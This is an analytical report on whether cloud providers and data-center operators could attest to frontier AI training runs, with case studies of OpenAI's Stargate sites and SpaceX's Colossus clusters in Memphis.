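# Frontier AI training on owned and dedicated clusters, and how much of it cloud providers could attest

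## The proposal that cloud providers vouch for AI training runs

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Companies produce them in training runs, each of which is one continuous effort to make or improve a model by computation on many chips, often tens of thousands working together in one place. Inference, which is running a finished model to answer users or do tasks, needs much the same hardware. Few companies train frontier models. Outside China, the leading developers are OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI).

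Bigger runs tend to give more capable models, and big runs need buildings full of expensive chips, which outsiders can count more easily than they can count ideas or data. Many proposals for supervising or slowing AI development therefore deal in computing power, or compute. A developer might promise not to start a run above a certain size, or to give its rivals notice before it does. Somebody then has to check. One candidate is the cloud provider, the company that rents out the machines, which would tell others what large training runs its customers carry out. Such a statement, if others can rely on it, is an attestation. (Chip engineers use the same word for a cryptographic check of the software on a chip, which is something else.)

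### Why the developer's own word is not enough

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposed a joint limit on training in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause together when a test finds some, and resume only once they reach certain safety thresholds.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Fortune 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk also called for slower development that month, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The accord that leaders of six companies signed at the White House on September 29 was more modest. *Trump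 says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard 2026) describes voluntary steps: internal controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. It mentions no cap on training runs. The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan 2026).

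Going further is difficult for the reason given in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep it than if both break it. A developer that holds back while a rival trains in secret falls behind, so it will want evidence that goes beyond the rival's assurance, which is as easy to give when false as when true. Anthropic's own conduct is an example. In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out voluntary actions that the company had taken toward the principles he proposes for AI legislation. A competitor deciding whether to do the same can rely on Anthropic's account of those actions, and perhaps on that of the outside evaluators to whom Amodei has promised "employee-like access".

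Promises of notice and promises of restraint both depend on the negative claim that the developer carried out no large runs apart from those it announced. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how a developer could prove such a claim. The developer has to account for every job in its data centers, show that none of them contributed to a forbidden run, and show that the jobs together add up to the data centers' full capacity. The proof fails if the developer omits even one building. Lifland (2026) notes in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can cheat by misleading auditors about the machines they are watching or by doing the forbidden work on machines they are not watching.

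*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log all the computing it uses and that a third party verify the log. The third party would need something to check the log against, preferably records that the developer did not write.

### From banks to data centers

Cloud providers already keep records of that kind for billing, which is much of their appeal as witnesses. Specially built verification tools might reveal more, but David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, judges in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that they are not ready for use.

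*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that the US government require providers to identify their largest customers, a scheme modeled on banking rules. The paper credits Microsoft with calling for this earlier. For customers above some threshold of total computation, a provider would establish who the customer is and who ultimately owns it, ask what the computing is for, watch for use that does not fit the stated purpose, and report high-risk customers to the government. Providers bill for chips by the hour, so they can work out a customer's total computation without looking at its code or data. They can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a chip seller loses control of the chip once it is sold. The proposal was partly a response to a gap in export controls, since Chinese organizations that could not buy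 advanced American chips could still rent time on them.

Egan and Heim also draw two warnings from banking. From 1972, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but regulators did not enforce the rule and few banks complied until 1985, when the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Customers also learned to split large sums into deposits just under the reporting limit. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several providers, none of which would see anything unusual.

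*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest statement of the idea. It argues that cloud providers are convenient intermediaries between governments and AI companies because each provider typically serves several AI companies, few providers can supply computing on the necessary scale, and frontier developers already stand out by the size of their orders. It assigns providers four roles.

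As a securer, the provider protects the customer's models and data from theft with physical and digital security. As a record keeper, it collects and keeps information on who used which machines and for how long. Providers already do much of this, and it requires no judgment about what the customer was doing. As a verifier, the provider must make such judgments, actively checking a customer's identity and its account of its own work. Heim and colleagues imagine a customer that says it is training several small models rather than a single large one, which might fall under stricter rules. The provider compares the declaration with the actual use and flags a mismatch for investigation. As an enforcer, the provider can refuse, limit or withdraw access. Heim and colleagues separate enforcement from verification because a provider that finds a violation might pass the case to a regulator, and a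 regulator might order a cutoff based on evidence from elsewhere.

For promises between developers, the provider's roles as record keeper and verifier matter most. Heim and colleagues wrote mainly about regulation, and their case study was Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A law can require the provider to report, but a private agreement between developers would not, and the provider's contract with its customer may well require confidentiality. The developers would presumably have to write permission for attestation into their cloud contracts. That seems solvable if they want the agreement to work.

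### What providers already record

Heim and colleagues sort the information a provider might use into five kinds. They drew on the privacy policies of large and small providers, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, CoreWeave and Fluidstack, and on interviews with six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

| Kind of data | Examples | Do providers already collect it? | Could a customer disguise it? |
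|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing | Hardware ordered, hours of use | Yes | Hardly, or not at all |
| Cluster | Power draw, network traffic between machines | Yes, to keep the service healthy | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
| Node (a single machine) | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | In part, probably at a cost in performance |
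| Workload | Code, training data, settings | No, by design | Not applicable while nobody collects it |

Billing data are crude but hard to falsify. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours of use gives an upper limit on the size of any single run the customer could have carried out on them. This is the simplest form of compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a customer used or could have used. The cluster and node data are telemetry, or measurements taken from running machines. They can be used for workload classification, which means judging whether the machines are training a model, running one, or doing something else. Training at scale keeps many chips steadily busy and produces regular patterns of traffic between them, with little going out to the internet. A customer can obscure this pattern, but doing so would waste expensive computing.

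Providers do not normally look at a customer's code or data, and many sell that privacy as part of the service. Heim and colleagues hope that special hardware might one day let a customer prove a fact about its work, such as which test it ran on a model, without revealing the rest. Until then, a provider might be able to say that a large training run took place and roughly how much computing it could have used, but not what data the model was trained on or what the model can do.

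The table describes providers' usual practice, but a company that leases an entire building for years can bargain over what the provider may measure. It may also rent bare metal, which means whole physical machines whose operating system the customer controls. The provider may then be unable to get the node data unless the customer agrees to share them.

### When the provider is the developer, or close to it

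Heim and colleagues meant their scheme to cover companies that supply computing mainly to themselves, such as Meta, as well as those that sell it to others. They preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud provider" partly for this reason, and they wrote that a technology company should not be able to escape the rules by labeling its use "internal provisions". Egan and Heim had been more tentative the year before. They thought it could be desirable for companies with large in-house capacity to monitor themselves and keep records, but left the matter to further research.

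Heim and colleagues also recognized a conflict of interest. They observed that many developers run their own data centers and that others have close financial ties to their providers, as OpenAI had with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon. In such cases they saw "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting", because both parties profit from rapid progress. Their suggested remedies, which include whistleblower schemes and direct inspection by a regulator, involve someone other than the provider. Outside checks matter because a rule that covers in-house computing can require a company to keep records, but those records still come from the developer. An auditor who checks them against the developer's own log is comparing two documents from the same source.

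### Who does what at a large site

Heim and colleagues treat the compute provider as a single legal entity that owns and operates data centers. At a very large site, several companies can divide ownership and operation among themselves, and some could vouch for a training run better than others.

One company may own the land while another builds the data center and its electrical supply. Together they could tell an outsider the site's IT power, which is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment, excluding cooling and other overhead. IT power limits how many chips can run at once, but the landowner and the builder may not know what the chips are doing. A third company, the chip owner, may own neither the land nor the building. It could use its purchase records to report how many chips of each type it has installed. Because chip types differ greatly in speed, analysts often convert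 these counts into H100-equivalents (H100e), where one H100e is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip at peak speed.

The operator runs the machines from day to day. Its staff replace failed parts and watch the telemetry, so the operator is the party that could report on the cluster's use as well as its size. The tenant rents the machines and decides what runs on them. In a cluster for frontier training, the tenant is the developer, the party whose promise is in question.

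A single company can fill several of these roles. The hyperscalers, the largest owners of data centers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), often fill most of them. Neoclouds, newer companies such as CoreWeave that mainly rent out AI chips, may own and operate the chips in someone else's building. Three broad arrangements result, and an imaginary developer called Larch can use each in turn.

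General cloud is capacity that many customers share and that the provider runs through its standard services. The provider both owns and operates the chips, and its customers change over time. When Larch is a young company, it rents 400 chips for two weeks at the list price to try out an idea. The provider then rents the same chips to a hospital group.

A dedicated cluster belongs to someone other than the developer, but its owner reserves it for that developer, usually for years. Larch, now larger, signs a five-year contract for all 100,000 chips in a new building. A property fund owns the site, and a cloud company buys the chips and employs the technicians.

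In an owned cluster, the developer or its parent company owns the chips, runs them and trains on them. Larch buys 100,000 chips, installs them in a converted factory and hires the technicians itself. No cloud provider rents it the machines or bills it for chip-hours, so only Larch holds the records that would otherwise help a provider vouch for its training runs.

Whether anyone can vouch for the work in a cluster depends on whether it has an operator independent of the developer, and on what that operator can see. Larch, for example, might lease its 100,000 chips from the cloud company but have its own engineers run them. The cluster would still be labeled dedicated, and the cloud company would still own the chips, but it could report little beyond the number of chips and the dates of the lease.

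Operators vary in how independent they are of the developers who use their clusters. An operator may be a separate company with its own staff and still hold shares in its tenant, or depend on that tenant for most of its income. When the operator is the developer itself, it needs checking as much as anyone. Technical work on verification often assumes this last case. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, the operator of the cluster is the "Prover", who has to convince an outside "Verifier" that no undeclared work took place. Heim and colleagues, by contrast, usually treat the operator as the verifier. Coverage, the share of frontier compute that an operator independent of the developer could attest to, depends on how often operators can fill that role.

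Operators' visibility varies just as much. If the operator manages the machines with its own software, it may be able to measure how heavily each chip is used. If it provides bare metal, it may see only power draw and network traffic, and it would see even less if the tenant also ran the network inside the cluster.

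## Stargate: OpenAI's sites, owned and run by others

Stargate is a program to build data centers for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, at a stated cost of $500 billion. OpenAI launched it in January 2025 as a joint venture with the cloud company Oracle, the Japanese investment company SoftBank and MGX, an investor from Abu Dhabi. Other companies own and run the sites, though many people assume that OpenAI owns them. OpenAI's wording does little to correct this assumption. *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026), for example, refers to "our flagship Stargate site in Abilene, Texas".

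Other companies own the chips at every Stargate site. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, lists the owner and the user of most of the largest AI data centers. It lists OpenAI as the user of every Stargate site and names the owners as Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi technology company G42. The joint venture itself seems to have done little at first. It had reportedly signed no contracts by the time Oracle and OpenAI were already building without SoftBank, according to heise online's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers*. In practice, "Stargate" is a name for several separate deals with OpenAI.

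Most of the capacity is also not yet operating. OpenAI wrote in April 2026 that it had passed its goal of securing 10 gigawatts (GW) in the United States, three years early. "Securing" here means signing contracts. In the same month, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) put the operating capacity of the seven US sites at 0.6 GW, all of it in Abilene.

### Abilene, from the land up

Lancium owns the land at Abilene, a campus of about 1,000 acres. According to Glenn K. Lockwood's public notes, the location was attractive because it had surplus wind power. Crusoe, an AI infrastructure builder, put up eight data center buildings there. It may share ownership of them, since Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists Blue Owl, an investment firm, and Primary Digital Infrastructure among the project's partners. Electricity comes from the grid and from gas turbines on the site. Oracle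 owns the Nvidia chips inside the buildings, and OpenAI uses them. Abilene is therefore a dedicated cluster, with Oracle as the cloud company between OpenAI and the landlord.

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* traces the site's growth building by building:

| Date | Buildings running | Capacity (H100e) | IT power | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 127,000 | 103 MW | Satellite image, Crusoe's announcement |
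| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 255,000 | 206 MW | Completion date in a Texas state filing |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 509,000 | 412 MW | Satellite images, a statement by Oracle in April |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 764,000 | 618 MW | Oracle's call with investors |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | The pace of the earlier buildings |

Epoch AI usually estimates a data center's power from its cooling equipment, which is visible in satellite and aerial photographs. Its *Methodology* gives the example of a close-up of Abilene that shows a row of air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each. TechSpot reports that Epoch AI warns such estimates can vary by as much as a factor of two, depending on how fast the fans turn.

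The evidence for Abilene is better because Crusoe has disclosed that each building draws 103 MW of IT power and holds 50,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Each chip counts as about 2.5 H100e, which gives the 127,000 H100e per building. The photographs mainly help date the buildings. In September 2025, for example, Epoch AI judged that the first building was finished and the second was not, because cars were parked in neat rows beside the first while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second.

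Oracle's figures are consistent with this. Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures* quotes Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, telling investors in September that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings. He also said that Oracle had delivered 131,000 chips to Abilene in the latest quarter, 1.9 times as many as in the quarter before. That implies about 69,000 chips in the earlier quarter, which ended in May, and about 200,000 over the two quarters. If the first two buildings already held 100,000, the total is 300,000, or 50,000 for each of the six buildings. Epoch AI may have dated the third and fourth buildings slightly too early, because the chips delivered in the quarter that ended in May would not have filled both.

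The last two buildings are less certain because Oracle gave no date for them. In March, the eighth building looked roughly as the third had the previous September, and Epoch AI estimates that the third needed another seven months from then. Oracle has therefore confirmed about 764,000 H100e, and the 1.02 million figure is a reasonable estimate.

### Who runs the machines

Before the chips arrived, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that Oracle was responsible for sourcing and operating the Abilene supercomputer, according to Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI and Oracle to deploy 64,000 GB200 GPUs at Stargate Abilene*. OpenAI also wrote in an April 2026 post that the site runs on Oracle Cloud Infrastructure, and Oracle (2025) states that its Zettascale10 network design connects the chips. Oracle can therefore probably see the traffic between machines, which is one of the better signs of a training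 run. Crusoe's public statements concern the buildings, their power and the number of chips they hold.

None of the three companies appears to have said publicly whether OpenAI rents the machines as bare metal, who administers the operating systems, or who controls the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. "Operating" the supercomputer could mean all of this, or it could mean only replacing broken parts and keeping the network up while OpenAI's engineers do the rest. Oracle describes a finished building as "delivered to the customer", which is consistent with either arrangement. OpenAI has people for such work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI*, reports that Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI, now leads OpenAI's compute and data center units.

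Magouyrk did give investors one measurement, a utilization rate of 97.9% for the chips in Oracle's whole fleet. He mentioned it alongside contract renewals, so it probably means the share of chips that customers were renting, which Oracle could calculate from its bills. If it was instead measured inside the machines, it would show that Oracle can see how busy its customers' chips are.

The companies have been more open about what OpenAI trained in Abilene. OpenAI said that it trained GPT-5.5, its newest model in April 2026, there and that the site used Nvidia's GB200 systems. In September, Magouyrk told investors that OpenAI had trained GPT-6 Astra there too. Neither company said how many chips the training used, how long it took, or whether some of it took place elsewhere.

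Magouyrk's remark already resembles an attestation, since Oracle operates the cluster and told outsiders which model was trained on it. He also made the remark to investors, whom it is illegal to mislead. But Oracle may have known about GPT-6 Astra only because OpenAI told it, and OpenAI had already released the model, so confirming its origin caused no one any trouble. It would be harder for Oracle to confirm that no other large run took place.

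### The expansion that went to Microsoft

OpenAI had planned to expand the Abilene site from 1.2 GW to 2.1 GW of total power, which includes cooling and other overhead. Crews began clearing land for the expansion in November 2025. Then OpenAI and Oracle withdrew, and OpenAI decided to put the capacity at other sites. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest, but by March 2026 Microsoft had taken the expansion site.

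Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* forecasts two buildings with 336 MW of IT power each, the first in September 2027 and the second in November. Together they would hold about 1.48 million H100e, nearly 50% more than the eight buildings next door. Microsoft will own the chips and probably use them itself.

Two neighboring clusters by the same builder will then have different owners, and Oracle could attest to only one of them. Neither satellite images nor the town's name would show where one owner's cluster ends and the other's begins. OpenAI may one day use both, since Epoch AI lists it as a user of Microsoft's Fairwater data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta. The expansion changed hands within months, after work on the ground had started, so a list of who can attest to which cluster would need frequent revision.

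### SoftBank's sites and G42's

Oracle is due to own the chips at most of the other Stargate sites. The table combines Epoch AI's April 2026 overview with its later pages on individual sites, including *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate UAE*.

| Site | Builder | Chip owner | Planned capacity (million H100e) | Expected completion |
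|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe | Oracle | 1.0 | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Vantage | Oracle | 3.6 | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | STACK Infrastructure | Oracle | 5.1 | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage | Oracle | 2.6 | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital | Oracle | 2.9 | Late 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | SoftBank | 2.5 | Late 2028 |
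| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | SoftBank | Under 0.3 | Unknown |
| Abu Dhabi, UAE | G42 | Probably G42 | 2.0 | Early 2028 |

If everything goes to plan, Oracle will own about three quarters of this capacity. Abilene is the only site known to be running. Epoch AI expects the first building at Shackelford County to start operating in August 2027. The first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi could be opening about now, but that estimate is based on a satellite image from November 2025.

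SoftBank's ownership is less certain than the table suggests. Epoch AI inferred it from announcements in 2025. SoftBank Group announced that year in *OpenAI, Oracle, and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data center* that SB Energy, a SoftBank company that develops data centers and power plants, would provide "powered infrastructure" at Milam County. This seems to mean a building with electricity, and it leaves open who supplies the computers. In January 2026 OpenAI signed a 1.2 GW lease for the site with SB Energy, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). As part of the same arrangement, OpenAI and SoftBank each invested $500 million in SB Energy, which made OpenAI a part-owner of the company.

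The building will follow OpenAI's design. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn't finance its data centers so it took control of hardware* cites a report that OpenAI's control extends to the cluster's architecture, racks, cooling and power supply. Design control is much weaker than ownership, but it could affect verification because OpenAI may be able to decide which measuring instruments the site has and who receives their readings.

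SoftBank Group's *Global Tech Alliance Launches Stargate UAE* (2025) says that G42 will build the Abu Dhabi cluster and that OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, but does not explain how the two companies will divide the work. If Oracle runs the machines, the arrangement will resemble the one at Abilene, except that the chips will have a different owner. If OpenAI runs them, the developer will also be the operator, in a foreign country and on hardware it does not own. The number of chips should be easier to establish here than elsewhere, because the chips need American export approval. Epoch AI cites reported agreements that would let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

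In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power in Pike County, Ohio, on and around a former uranium enrichment plant. The first 800 MW should be ready in 2028, and construction will continue until 2032. The full project would have more IT power than the seven US sites in the table combined. Those sites add up to a little over 9 GW of total power. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts total power at about 1.3 times IT power, so they would have roughly 7 GW of IT power.

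SB Energy will build, own and operate the Ohio campus. Nvidia will be the only supplier of AI hardware and will also invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy, according to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises SB Energy on 20-Year Lease with OpenAI* (2026). Nvidia has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant appears, according to Deutscher's *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (2026). Under that agreement, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy had to sell the site for less than its value.

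Nobody has announced who will own the chips in Ohio. OpenAI describes Nvidia's credit support as covering land, power and building shells, so the lease probably does not include the computers. OpenAI also says it is working with Nvidia on design, testing and commissioning, and it mentions no cloud company.

### What OpenAI owns itself

There is no public evidence that OpenAI owns a large data center or a large stock of chips. OpenAI owns none of the sites where Epoch AI lists it as a user. It presumably has some machines of its own for testing, but it has not published how many.

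According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI became interested in controlling hardware design because it failed to finance its own data centers. *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the Ohio deal as completing the company's shift from building data centers to renting them. OpenAI says its approach is "intentionally partner-centric" because no company could build so much alone. In November 2026, it agreed to rent 457 MW of AMD-based capacity for six years from the neocloud TensorWave (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). It also rents from CoreWeave.

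OpenAI now designs chips, so it could become a chip owner without building any sites. In *Inside OpenAI's First Chip*, Lorica (2026) interviewed OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, about Jalapeño, an AI chip that the company hopes will make inference cheaper. But a chip's designer doesn't necessarily buy it or decide where it goes, and OpenAI has not made clear who will own Jalapeño chips in large numbers.

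OpenAI may also come to own chips that Oracle operates. At the end of May 2026, Oracle had $638 billion in signed but unfulfilled contracts. It said that most of the growth over the preceding half-year came from large AI contracts in which the customer either paid for the chips in advance or bought them and handed them to Oracle. Magouyrk calls the second kind "bring your own hardware". Oracle does not name the customers, so it is unclear whether OpenAI is among them. If OpenAI did own the chips, that would weaken an attestation only slightly, as long as Oracle actually ran the machines.

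### Who could sign

Oracle is the obvious company to sign an attestation for Abilene. It has its purchase records, knows when it handed over each building, and in some sense operates the cluster, so it could certify how many chips OpenAI had and for how long. Lancium could confirm who occupies its land, and Crusoe could probably report how much electricity the buildings draw.

Outsiders already know much of this from Epoch AI's photographs and Oracle's calls with investors. A signed statement would be more useful if it also covered what the chips were doing. Whether Oracle could provide that depends on who administers the machines, which the companies have not disclosed.

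Oracle is a separate company from OpenAI, but it has a lot to lose by offending it. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, and OpenAI is the only tenant. Oracle spent $28.45 billion on capital projects in the quarter that ended in August, of which customers prepaid about $10.5 billion, and it had negative free cash flow. It would therefore be reluctant to accuse OpenAI of breaking a promise. But Oracle does have other customers. Oracle (2026) reported delivering more than 300,000 chips to AI customers since the end of May, and fewer than half of them went to Abilene. According to Magouyrk, customers also pay 20% more than before when contracts for older chips come up for renewal or resale. Oracle might therefore find new tenants if OpenAI left, though perhaps not quickly for a million H100e in one place.

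The Milam County site may have no equivalent of Oracle. If SoftBank buys the chips, it will know how many it has. But SoftBank is an investor with no cloud business on Oracle's scale, so another company would probably have to run them. SoftBank could hire a cloud company, which could then sign an attestation as Oracle might in Abilene. SB Energy could run them, but its business is buildings and power, and it is partly owned by OpenAI. OpenAI could also run the chips itself, in which case SoftBank could attest to little more than their number.

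In Abilene, OpenAI rents computers from a cloud provider, but in Milam County and Pike County it leases buildings from their owners. If OpenAI buys and runs its own cluster in Pike County, SB Energy's electricity meters may provide the best independent record of its work there.

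## Colossus: a developer's own cluster, partly rented to its rivals

Colossus is a pair of data centers in Memphis, Tennessee, that Elon Musk's AI company xAI built to train its Grok models. When the first opened in 2024, it was the clearest case of an owned cluster among the large sites, because xAI owned the chips, ran the machines and trained its own models on them. Since xAI didn't rent the chips, no cloud provider could confirm how many there were, whereas Oracle can at least confirm how many OpenAI rents at Abilene.

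In February 2026, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, absorbed xAI, and it now runs the AI business as SpaceXAI. In May it rented the whole of the first site to Anthropic, one of its main competitors in AI, and soon added part of the second. Anthropic's work in Memphis therefore has an operator that is independent of Anthropic but is also a rival.

### One owner, from the chips to the power supply

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a June document for investors, says the company owns and operates both sites. It lists "full ownership of training infrastructure" among the reasons Grok has improved quickly. Two details in the filing slightly complicate these ownership claims.

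The first concerns legal title. SpaceX's debts include obligations for "certain AI infrastructure assets recorded as failed sale-leaseback transactions". In a sale-leaseback, a company sells equipment to an investor and rents it back. Accountants record the deal as failed when it works more like a loan. An investor may therefore hold title to some of the machines. The investor would know what it had bought, but SpaceX would still operate the machines.

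SpaceX also names higher cloud computing costs as a main reason its AI business lost more money in 2025. xAI evidently rented computing from cloud providers as well, and they could in principle have attested to that part of its work. But the AI business includes the social network X, so some of the spending may have had nothing to do with training.

Outside electricity records are weaker evidence here than at most sites, because SpaceX generates power "behind the meter", meaning that it never passes through the utility's meter. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, where xAI may have expected faster approval. The utility's bills would understate the site's consumption, so an investigator would also need the gas supplier's records.

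### From 100,000 chips to more than a million H100e

The figures for Colossus 1 below come from the companies. Those for Colossus 2 are Epoch AI's estimates.

| Date | Site | Chips running | Capacity (H100e) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 H100 | 100,000 | 130 MW |
| May 2026 | Colossus 1 | Over 220,000, of mixed types | Over 220,000 | Over 300 MW |
| October 2025 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB200 | 278,000 | 239 MW |
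| April 2026 | Colossus 2 | 110,000 GB300 added | 556,000 | 490 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 220,000 GB300 added | 1,112,000 | 946 MW |
| February 2027 (projected) | Colossus 2 | Third building added | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW |

SpaceX built these clusters unusually fast. It brought the first cluster at Colossus 1 online in 122 days by reusing the shell of a factory, and needed only 64 days for the second cluster at Colossus 2.

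The June estimate for Colossus 2 is less certain than the two before it. SpaceX had told investors to expect at least 220,000 more chips in the next phase, and Epoch AI checked whether the site could support them. It found enough cooling for about 850 MW of computing equipment and enough power generation for about 900 MW. This makes the expansion plausible, but cooling equipment can be installed before the chips arrive.

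SpaceX publishes a measure called "Nameplate Compute Draw", the number of installed chips multiplied by each chip's rated power. It reached 1.0 GW on March 31. The Colossus 2 clusters that SpaceX describes as online by then account for only about 430 MW, and Colossus 1 for a little over 300 MW, so the total may include chips that were installed but not yet working. SpaceX warns that the measure does not represent actual consumption or use, so it could not serve as a record of training.

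By these estimates, Colossus 2 has about 9% more capacity than the eight buildings at Abilene. SpaceX believes it owns the largest AI training clusters in the world. Colossus 2 has probably grown since June, and its capacity at the end of 2026 is most likely between 1.1 and 1.8 million H100e.

### The tenants arrive

The first outside user was Cursor, which makes AI tools for programmers. Under an April 2026 agreement, SpaceX supplies Cursor with computing power, and the two companies work together to improve models, including Grok. SpaceX also obtained the right to buy Cursor for $60 billion in shares.

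Anthropic followed on May 6. It took the full capacity of Colossus 1, according to Quartz. Its chief compute officer, Tom Brown, soon announced that it would also use Colossus 2. Google's agreement became public in June through another SpaceX filing, and *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors) gives the terms. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX signed Reflection AI, a smaller developer, the same month.

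| Tenant | Capacity | Monthly price | Term | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (terms in June) | About 325,000 chips | $1.25 billion | To May 2029 | 90 days, after the first three months |
| Anthropic (terms in October) | Not stated | About $3.1 billion once complete | Into 2029 | 90 days, from January and March 2027 |
| Google | 110,000 chips | $920 million | October 2026 to June 2029 | 90 days, after December 31, 2026 |
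| Reflection AI | Not stated | $150 million | To 2029 | Not stated |

In May, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put Anthropic's total commitment at just under $45 billion. By late September the limit was $84.5 billion, according to a Reuters reading of Anthropic's stock market filing, reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). The version Anthropic filed on October 26 raised the limit to $120.5 billion, as Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) found by comparing the two companies' documents. Anthropic expected to have all of the capacity in December.

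These totals hold only if nobody ends a deal early. Musk described the original deal in May as a 180-day lease that could then be ended with 90 days' notice, and wrote that the short term was SpaceX's idea. He added that "if compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", according to Cape Fear Advisors in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*.

There seems to be no public figure for the tenants' share of Colossus 2, but prices allow a rough estimate. In June Anthropic had about 325,000 chips. About 220,000 were at Colossus 1 and the other 105,000 at Colossus 2, where they made up nearly a quarter of the total. Google pays about $8,400 a month per chip. If Anthropic pays the same rate for the chips it has added since June, its extra $1.85 billion a month covers about 220,000 more. Including Google's 110,000, the tenants would then have roughly 435,000 chips outside Colossus 1, almost exactly as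 many as Colossus 2 held in June.

SpaceX can hardly have rented out the whole site, because it was training Grok-5 there. It may have installed many more chips since June or placed some tenants elsewhere, or Anthropic may pay more per chip than Google. Even so, the tenants probably use a large part of SpaceX's AI capacity, perhaps most of it. *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two tenants now bring in more than half of SpaceX's income and that Musk has sidelined internal projects such as the image generator Grok Imagine.

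### Why SpaceX let Colossus 1 go

SpaceX told investors that the Anthropic deal was a way to "monetize unused compute capacity". *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes Bloomberg reporting that suggests the capacity was unused because SpaceX's engineers had trouble using it. They had tried to link Colossus 1 with two other campuses more than 10 miles away and ran into delays on the connection. Colossus 1 also had an aging internal network and several generations of Nvidia chips, whereas the newer sites have only Blackwell chips.

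Such problems matter most for large training runs. Chips that train one model together must exchange results continually, so a slow connection leaves many of them waiting, and a mixed cluster tends to run at the pace of its slowest chips. Inference is less affected because a user's question needs only a small group of chips, and one group can answer without waiting for another. So a building that disappointed SpaceX as part of a larger training cluster could suit a customer that mainly wanted to serve more users.

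Anthropic said the deal would "substantially" increase its computing resources and let it raise usage limits, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that the capacity would go primarily to inference for Claude subscribers, while SpaceX moved its own training to Colossus 2.

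"Primarily" doesn't rule out some training, and the statement dates from May, when Anthropic was paying less than half of what it has since agreed to pay. xAI trained Grok models at Colossus 1, so the machines there can handle training, and the Blackwell chips at Colossus 2 are the same kind that SpaceX uses for Grok-5. Anthropic has other places to train, notably Amazon's sites. But a promise about training runs would have to cover Memphis too, because nothing in the published terms limits Anthropic to inference.

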